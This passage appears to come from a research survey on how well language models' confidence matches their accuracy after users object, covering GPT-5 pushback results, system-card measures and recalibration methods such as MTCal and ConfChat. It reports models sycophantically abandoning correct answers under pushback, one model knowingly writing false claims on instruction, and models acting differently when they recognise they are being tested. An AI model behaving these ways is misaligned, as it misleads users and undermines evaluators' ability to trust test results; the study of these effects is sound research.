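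The study didn't measure confidence, but its results for the research questions allow a rough calculation of how confident GPT-5 should have been. GPT-5's first answers were right 70.9% of the time. Over four objections, it abandoned 88.4% of the right answers and 68.4% of the wrong ones. The right answers it kept made up $0.709 \times 0.116 = 8.2\%$ of all questions, and the wrong ones $0.291 \times 0.316 = 9.2\%$, so 47% of the answers it kept were right. An answer that GPT-5 kept through four objections was therefore less likely to be right than a first answer nobody had questioned, even though a user might reasonably take a model's persistence as a sign that it knows the answer.

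By the same calculation, GPT-4.1's accuracy falls from 40% to about 12% among the answers it kept. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model that gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, accuracy rises from 53% to about 62%. Whether a calibrated model should become more or less confident in an answer it has kept therefore depends on the model.

The answer "maybe" may explain part of this pattern. Kim and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose that answer and stick to it. If "maybe" was often wrong but easy to defend, it would make the answers the models kept less accurate, even if the models had no general tendency to keep wrong answers.

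Comparisons between developers need more caution. The Claude models ran without extended thinking and with replies limited to 300 tokens, and they received different instructions for the research questions because they had refused the original ones. The results also depended on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 500 of the diagnostic cases, it found fewer changes of answer in every model, but the order of the three developers stayed the same.

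### What developers and benchmarks publish

Developers can see the probabilities that outsiders can't, so they could publish much better evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than 200 pages long, but none of its headings mentions calibration. Three of its measures are closely related to calibration.

The first is a sycophancy score. AI investigators ran about 4,100 test scenarios on each model and rated its behaviour, counting excessive praise, agreement or contrition as sycophancy. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models overall. The rating doesn't measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic analysed model internals and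 connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the results.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web search. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstaining counts as zero. This is the same scoring rule as in the experiments on stakes with a penalty of 1. A model could score 0.57 by getting 57% of the questions right and abstaining on the rest, or by getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Anthropic also publishes the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers, but these don't show how confident the model was in each answer.

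MASK, a test of honesty, comes closest to testing pushback. It first establishes what the model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when a user or a developer's instructions push it to. Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models, mostly because it followed instructions to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, it identified the claims as false but treated them as low in harm. In such cases, a confidence score is useful only if it refers to the claim in the reply, because a model could be highly confident, and right, that what it wrote is false.

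Published error rates leave the same gap. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. If all other answers were right, a model that always stated 0.88 confidence would have gone from well calibrated to 8 points underconfident while becoming far more reliable. Anthropic's newest card also uses "calibrated" in a different sense. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", meaning that it overrates the originality of minor variations on existing research.

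Humanity's Last Exam is unusual among well-known benchmarks because it scores calibration as well as accuracy. The model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and the benchmark computes a root mean square version of ECE, as AssertBench does. This score is useful, but it depends heavily on how hard the questions are for the model. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 70 points when it gets 20% of the questions right and 30 points when it gets 60% right. Calibration error can therefore fall between model generations even if the newer models are no better at recognising their own mistakes.

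In the standard version of the exam, the model also answers each question once, and no user objects to its answer. None of these published figures measures how confidence compares with accuracy after a user objects.

### Why real conversations are hard to use

Logs of real conversations would avoid scripted objections, but they rarely contain the correct answers and confidence levels that a calibration test needs. Many requests are for advice or writing and have no single right answer. When a request does have one, someone has to establish it afterwards, as the WildChat study did by using a language model as the judge. Assistants also seldom state a numerical confidence unless the user asks.

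The user's reaction is a poor substitute for grading the answer. In the earlier example of users who object mostly to wrong answers, 80 of the 200 disputed answers were right. A model that gave in every time might please all 200 users, although at least 80 of them were mistaken. An audit based on satisfaction would then count those 80 reversals as successes.

Users also differ in what they object to. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and half its users are experts who dispute 5% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The other half are novices who dispute 10% of both. (These rates are invented.)

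| Who objects | Disputed answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Experts | 29% |
| Novices | 80% |
| Both together | 50% |

An auditor who graded every disputed answer in the log would conclude that confidence should fall to 0.50 after an objection. That is 0.21 too high when an expert objects and 0.30 too low when a novice does. Logs seldom record whether the user was an expert or a novice, although the content of the objection may give a clue.

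The conversations used in tests are also a selected sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests built to represent difficult examples from real use, which shows that the company can turn its logs into evaluations. OpenAI chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The tests also grade whether a reply complies with safety policy, not whether a factual answer is correct.

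A developer could get closer by drawing a random sample of factual conversations in which users objected. It could replay each one up to the objection and record the model's next answer and confidence. Experts who had not seen the user's opinion could then grade the answers. Detecting a ten-point error at one confidence level would take roughly 137 graded answers, as in the earlier calculation for a single context. If users dispute 5% of factual answers, the developer would have to search about 2,700 answers to find 137 disputed ones. The replay would still be imperfect for a new model, because the user was objecting to an older model's answer and might have accepted the new model's.

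## Tests of methods that correct confidence by group or turn

A developer who has graded answers from conversations with and without pushback can use them to correct the model's confidence. The simplest method is to fit a separate recalibration curve for each context. Each curve maps raw confidence to the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. In the invented example, where the model always states 0.80, the neutral curve maps 0.80 to 0.95 and the pushback curve maps it to 0.65.

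### Why one adjustment for all contexts can fail

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the log odds of every confidence $p$ by the same number $\tau$ to get a new confidence $p'$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Values of $\tau$ below 1 push confidence away from 0.5, and values above 1 pull it towards 0.5. If the model states 0.80 in both contexts, its corrected confidence will be the same in both for any $\tau$. The table shows each method's best possible result when 10% of conversations contain pushback.

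| Correction | Neutral | After pushback | Pooled ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.0880 |
| One temperature ($\tau \approx 0.57$) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.0736 |
| Separate curves | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.0655 |

The single temperature gives a perfect pooled ECE and a better Brier score, but it raises overconfidence after pushback from 15 points to 27. Any other curve that uses only the confidence has the same problem.

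A single curve can correct underconfidence in one context and overconfidence in another if the model's stated confidence differs between them. If the model stated 0.90 in neutral conversations and 0.70 after pushback, one flexible curve could map 0.90 to 0.95 and 0.70 to 0.65. Temperature scaling couldn't make both changes, because it moves both numbers away from 0.5 or both towards it.

To fit separate curves, a developer needs graded answers from every context. Replacing a confidence of 0.80 with the accuracy observed in $n$ graded answers after pushback adds an average squared error of $0.65 \times 0.35 / n$ from chance. With more than 10 answers, this is less than the 0.0225 that the correction removes. If the original error were 5 points instead of 15, the developer would need more than 91 answers. A curve with several confidence levels needs that many at each level.

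### Groups made from prompts

Early work on language models had to find suitable groups first, because prompts don't come with labels such as age or nationality. To form groups, Detommaso and colleagues clustered prompts with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They also had the model answer yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is about mathematics. They then applied multicalibration to the P(True) scores of four open models.

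The standard multicalibration algorithm overfitted, so the researchers changed it in three ways. Their version corrects larger sets of answers, such as all answers in a group whose confidence is below a given level. It fits a small curve to each set instead of adding a constant, and it stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves. The table shows average Brier scores with the clustered groups.

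| Dataset | Uncorrected | One global curve | Standard multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The improved version did best on all four datasets, but a single global curve achieved about 95% or more of that gain. The raw scores were so badly calibrated overall that most of the error was common to all groups. Correcting by group helped more on some MMLU topics. On security questions, the average squared calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.038 with the global curve and to 0.024 with the improved version using self-annotated groups. On law questions, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.010 and 0.009.

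Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, extended the approach to long answers. They had two small open models write biographies of public figures, split each biography into separate claims, and scored every claim. They used attributes of the people, alone and in pairs, to define 77 overlapping groups. They point out that groups that do not overlap are easier to handle, because a developer can calibrate each one separately.

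With Llama 2 7B and confidence based on repeated answers, one global Platt curve left a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 in the worst group (squared calibration errors of 0.00022 and 0.058). Adding one term per group to the curve reduced the worst group's gap to about 8 points. The overall Brier score improved only from 0.152 to 0.143, so a developer who looked at that score alone might conclude that the group terms were hardly worth adding.

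### A tree that finds the groups

Chen and colleagues use a decision tree to divide questions into eight groups with similar errors in confidence, based on the language model's final-layer representation of each question. They then fit a separate isotonic regression, a stepped curve that never goes down, to each group. The table shows results for confidence based on the consistency of repeated answers, converted to the running example's Brier scale.

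| Model and question | Measure | Uncorrected | One curve | Eight curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, composers of songs | Brier score | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| | Grouping loss | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, composers of songs | Brier score | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| | Grouping loss | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| LLaMA 7B, founders of businesses | Brier score | 0.250 | 0.119 | 0.116 |
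| | Grouping loss | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Correcting confidence with one curve increased the estimated grouping loss in all three cases. This can happen because isotonic regression often assigns the same new confidence to answers that had different raw confidences, which puts more dissimilar answers together. Using eight curves greatly reduced the loss for LLaMA's answers about composers but made little difference for founders, where there was little grouping loss to remove.

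The correction also improved calibration within groups defined by nationality or popularity, although the tree had no information about either. The correction had no clear advantage on open-ended questions such as why the sky is blue. It requires access to the model's internal representations, which commercial providers rarely give.

### Features instead of named groups

A more recent method, *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), reduces the need to list groups in advance. Meta uses it on hundreds of its machine learning models. A developer supplies features, such as a user's age and country, instead of groups such as "adults in the US". The method then trains many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. The trees also receive the current confidence as a feature, so they can find combinations such as "high confidence and a particular country". The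 method repeats this process with the corrected confidence until the error on validation data stops falling.

MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live tests. It also improved expected calibration error (ECE) for 86% of more than 120 other models. The method could use conversational features such as the turn number, the language and whether the last message contains an objection, but these tests did not cover chatbot confidence.

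In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) proved worst-case guarantees for a procedure of this kind, provided the trees or other models it trains are flexible enough. The procedure rounds confidence to a fixed set of values only once, at the end, while standard methods round at every step. Even the best possible method needs about 8 times as many graded answers to halve the permitted error, and standard methods need roughly 16 times as many.

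Other methods change where the confidence score comes from. Zhou and colleagues choose which of the model's layers to take the score from for each language, because the final layer is often poorly calibrated outside English. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) starts with a score from a verifier (a language model that checks answers) and refines it across overlapping groups of prompts and responses.

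### Correction with incomplete grades

Futami and Ishida showed that multicalibration can work without a complete set of right and wrong labels. One of their methods uses a sample of positive cases, a sample of unlabelled cases and the overall share of positives. For a language model, these would be answers known to be right, ungraded answers and overall accuracy.

In the half-and-half mix, for example, overall accuracy is 80%, and 325 of the 800 right answers (40.6%) come from conversations with pushback. Right answers after pushback therefore make up $0.80 \times 0.406 = 0.325$ of all answers. Pushback conversations are half of the total and have a confidence of 0.80, so if the model were calibrated, right answers after pushback would make up $0.50 \times 0.80 = 0.40$ of all answers. The difference is −0.075, and dividing it by the pushback share of 0.50 gives the error of −0.15. This calculation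 doesn't need any answers graded as wrong.

The result depends on the assumed overall accuracy. If the developer thought it was 85%, the estimated error would be only −0.11. The known right answers must also be a fair sample of all right answers, and answers that users marked as helpful might not be. Futami and Ishida tested the method on tables, images and a text classifier, and the corrections often reduced multicalibration error. Futami and Ishida did not test the method on the confidence of chat models.

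### When ordinary training is enough

Correcting confidence by group isn't always worthwhile. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. The table shows the calibration error in the worst group, measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

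| Model and data | No correction | One isotonic curve | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, health survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, health survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On tabular data, models that were calibrated overall tended to be calibrated within groups too, and multicalibration rarely helped them. It did help poorly calibrated models such as naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, but a single isotonic curve gave most of the same improvement. On image and text data, multicalibration sometimes cut the worst group's error by half or more, but a single curve worked better than multicalibration for DistilBERT, a small language model that Hansen and colleagues trained as a classifier.

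Multicalibration can also reduce accuracy, because it usually needs graded examples that could otherwise be used to train the model. For ResNet-56, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why training alone can be enough to correct confidence within groups. Correcting a group's error lowers the model's loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimize. If a simple rule could identify a group with consistently wrong confidence, a slightly larger network could include that rule and get a lower loss. A large enough network that has reached the lowest possible loss should therefore have few such errors. Hansen and colleagues caution that the proof assumes an idealized form of training.

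The argument also applies only to the probabilities that training optimizes, on data like the training data. A language model learns to predict the next token, and this may not calibrate the confidence it states after a user objects. The largest models in the study by Hansen and colleagues had about 90 million parameters, and the groups studied included comments that mention a religion but no conversations with pushback. The 20-point rise in Llama's calibration error after an objection is better evidence about pushback, and it shows that ordinary training was not enough to keep the model calibrated in that context.

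### MTCal

Zhang, Li and colleagues designed MTCal to correct that rise. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to estimate confidence at each turn.

1. Run conversations with scripted pushback and grade the answer at each turn. The researchers used 800 questions for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing.
2. At each turn, sort the answers into bins by sequence likelihood and compute the share of correct answers in each bin. This share is the target for every answer in the bin.
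3. Average the language model's final-layer activations over all tokens of the conversation and the answer.
4. Feed this average into a two-layer network that outputs a confidence, and train the network to minimize the squared difference between its output and the target.

To test whether separate targets for each turn matter, they also trained the same kind of network to reduce pooled ECE. The table shows the ECE of second answers to TriviaQA questions.

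| Model | Sequence likelihood | Network trained on pooled bins | MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.264 | 0.213 | 0.023 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.334 | 0.145 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.155 | 0.164 | 0.092 |

For Llama, MTCal reduced the error from 26.41% to 2.31%. The pooled version used the same activations, but its error was 21%, so most of MTCal's advantage over it must come from separating the turns.

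MTCal may not need the activations. Its training target depends only on the turn and the likelihood bin, so a network that fitted the target perfectly would give the same result as a separate likelihood curve for each turn. A developer could fit those curves from token probabilities alone. The researchers tested Platt scaling, but it left Llama's ECE on second answers at 0.264, which suggests that they fitted one curve to all turns. A comparison with one curve per turn would show how much the activations add.

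Computing the likelihood without the preceding conversation needs no training and achieves about three quarters of MTCal's improvement for Llama, but less than a third for Qwen. The researchers also tested Apricot, which trains a separate small language model on the text of the question and answer. Its ECE was 0.052 for Llama, 0.117 for Qwen and 0.092 for Gemma. Because Apricot doesn't read the main model's activations, a similar method could work for commercial models.

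### New questions but familiar pressure

MTCal also worked on question sets it had not seen. After training on TriviaQA, its calibration on two other datasets was only slightly worse than when it was trained on them directly, and much better than that of Platt scaling. But training and testing used the same eight pushback messages, so the experiment doesn't show how MTCal handles a new kind of pushback.

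Accuracy depends heavily on the user's message. With the accuracies Tran found for Qwen 2.5 7B, a calibration curve fitted only to messages that object without suggesting another answer would give confidence more than 50 points too low when the user supplies the right answer. MTCal takes the whole conversation as input, so it might distinguish the two kinds of message, but only if its training data include both.

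In one published conversation, MTCal's confidence estimate rose from 0.65 to 0.75 as Llama repeated a correct answer through two objections, then fell to 0.44 when Llama switched to a wrong one. The same rise would be a mistake for GPT-5 in the medical conversations, because the answers it kept there were less accurate than its first answers.

### Unknown contexts

MTCal uses the turn number to compute its training targets but doesn't receive it as a separate input, and neither Chen's tree nor MCGrad needs a list of groups. Users therefore don't have to label a conversation before these methods can correct the model's confidence. The developer still needs graded answers from similar conversations. Detommaso and colleagues state that their guarantees do not hold for prompts written to mislead the model.

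Mistakes in recognizing the context also weaken the correction. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of pushback conversations and 90% of neutral ones in the half-and-half mix. Accuracy is 68% among conversations it labels as pushback and 92% among the rest, so the corrected confidences are 0.68 and 0.92. Both are calibrated for the classifier's labels, but the average confidence in real pushback conversations is 0.70, still 5 points too high.

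### Calibration and discrimination

Zhang and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results don't show directly whether MTCal is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on TriviaQA, MTCal's Brier score over all turns was 0.200, compared with 0.222 for likelihood, but better calibration could explain that improvement.

MTCal's design gives little reason to expect it to rank answers better within a turn, because right and wrong answers in the same bin have the same target. Pooled AUROC could still rise because MTCal separates turns with different accuracy. In the running example, using a separate curve for each context raises pooled AUROC, although AUROC within each context stays at 0.50.

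One result suggests that MTCal can lose useful information. On science questions, Gemma's verbalized confidence had a pooled ECE of 0.164, about four times MTCal's 0.038. But the verbalized confidence had a better Brier score (0.107 against 0.122), so it probably separated right answers from wrong ones better than MTCal did. Recalibrating it by turn might have worked better than either.

### Changing the answer as well as the confidence

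A corrected confidence score can accurately reflect the damage from pushback without preventing it. In the running example, the model gives 325 right answers in 500 conversations with pushback. If its first answers to those questions were right as often as in neutral conversations, 475 were right, so pushback caused a net loss of 150 right answers. Lowering confidence to 0.65 lets the user see the risk but doesn't reduce that loss.

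An application could use the corrected scores to return to the first answer whenever that answer had the higher score. If a script objected to every answer, this would restore accuracy to 95%. Real objections may contain evidence, so the application would have to update its confidence in the first answer by Bayes' rule before comparing the scores.

ConfChat, also from Zhang and colleagues, uses MTCal's confidence while the model is writing. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens, adds each to the text in turn, and asks MTCal for a confidence. The token's score is

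$$s = 0.4\,p + 0.6\,c$$

where $p$ is the token's probability and $c$ is MTCal's confidence. In the first turn, ConfChat chooses the token with the highest score. In later turns, it also considers the candidates from the first turn, and a token that appears in both sets gets the sum of its two scores.

Suppose "Rome" scored 0.50 in the first turn. After the user objects, "Rome" scores 0.30 and "Paris", which was not a candidate in the first turn, scores 0.60. The total for "Rome" is 0.80, so the model keeps its first answer.

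ConfChat raised accuracy on first answers by 1.3% on average and kept accuracy relatively stable over later turns. It did better than warning the model about malicious users in a prompt or adding the model's likelihood score to the conversation. It is slower than ordinary text generation because it computes five confidences for every token. It also applies MTCal to unfinished answers, although MTCal was trained on complete ones.

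The added score favours the first answer whether it was right or wrong. If "Paris" is the right answer in the example, ConfChat keeps the error. Only one of the eight messages proposed an answer, which was a generated alternative or, for science questions, a wrong option from the exam. The experiment therefore did not test whether a user with good evidence can still correct the model. Models often became harder to correct in this way when Ma and colleagues trained them to resist unsupported pushback.
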